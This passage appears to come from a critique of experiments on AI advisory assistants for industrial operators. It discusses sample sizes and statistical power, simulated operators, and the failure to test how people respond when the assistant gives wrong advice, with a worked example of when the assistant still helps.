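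The samples were too small to detect moderate benefits. Suppose 36% of people succeed in the alarm flood without the assistant, as the Bayesian network estimates. With 21 people per group, the assistant would have to raise success to about 78% to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. Detecting a rise to 60%, which would still be useful, would take about 67 people per group. Dividing 92 volunteers among four set-ups allowed more comparisons but gave each one less statistical power. Two groups of 46 could have detected a rise to about 65%.

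Simulated operators could help with the shortage of participants. Abbas and colleagues hope to run whole experiments with them, and cite a 2023 study in which a computer model of an operator broadly matched the behaviour of 11 participants dealing with a disturbance. Such a model could help researchers reject poor displays before they recruit anyone. It would be a much less convincing test of surprise or misplaced trust, because it can only make the kinds of mistake its designers built into it.

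Because all these trials ran in simulators, the researchers could have used SAGAT to measure awareness better without needing more people. In the chemical plant trial, they could have frozen the simulation and asked operators which way the reactor temperature was moving and how long they had before it reached its limit. Asking before the outcome was clear would also have kept hindsight from influencing the answers.

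A more serious gap in both the factory and chemical trials is that the assistant gave good advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. This is a reasonable way to measure whether people follow instructions, but it cannot test whether they would notice bad advice. The people who followed the advice most closely did best, but they might have done worst if it had been wrong.

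A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose operators handle 80% of faults without an assistant, 90% when it gives correct advice and 40% when it gives wrong advice. If a fraction w of its advice is wrong, the share of faults they handle with it is:

0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

In an invented example, operators handle 80% of faults correctly on their own, 90% after correct advice from an assistant, and 40% after wrong advice. The assistant then helps as long as less than a fifth of its advice is wrong. If operators trusted it so completely that they handled only 10% of faults after wrong advice, the limit would fall to one in eight. A trial with perfect advice measures only the 90% figure, so researchers would have to include some wrong advice to estimate how operators perform after it.
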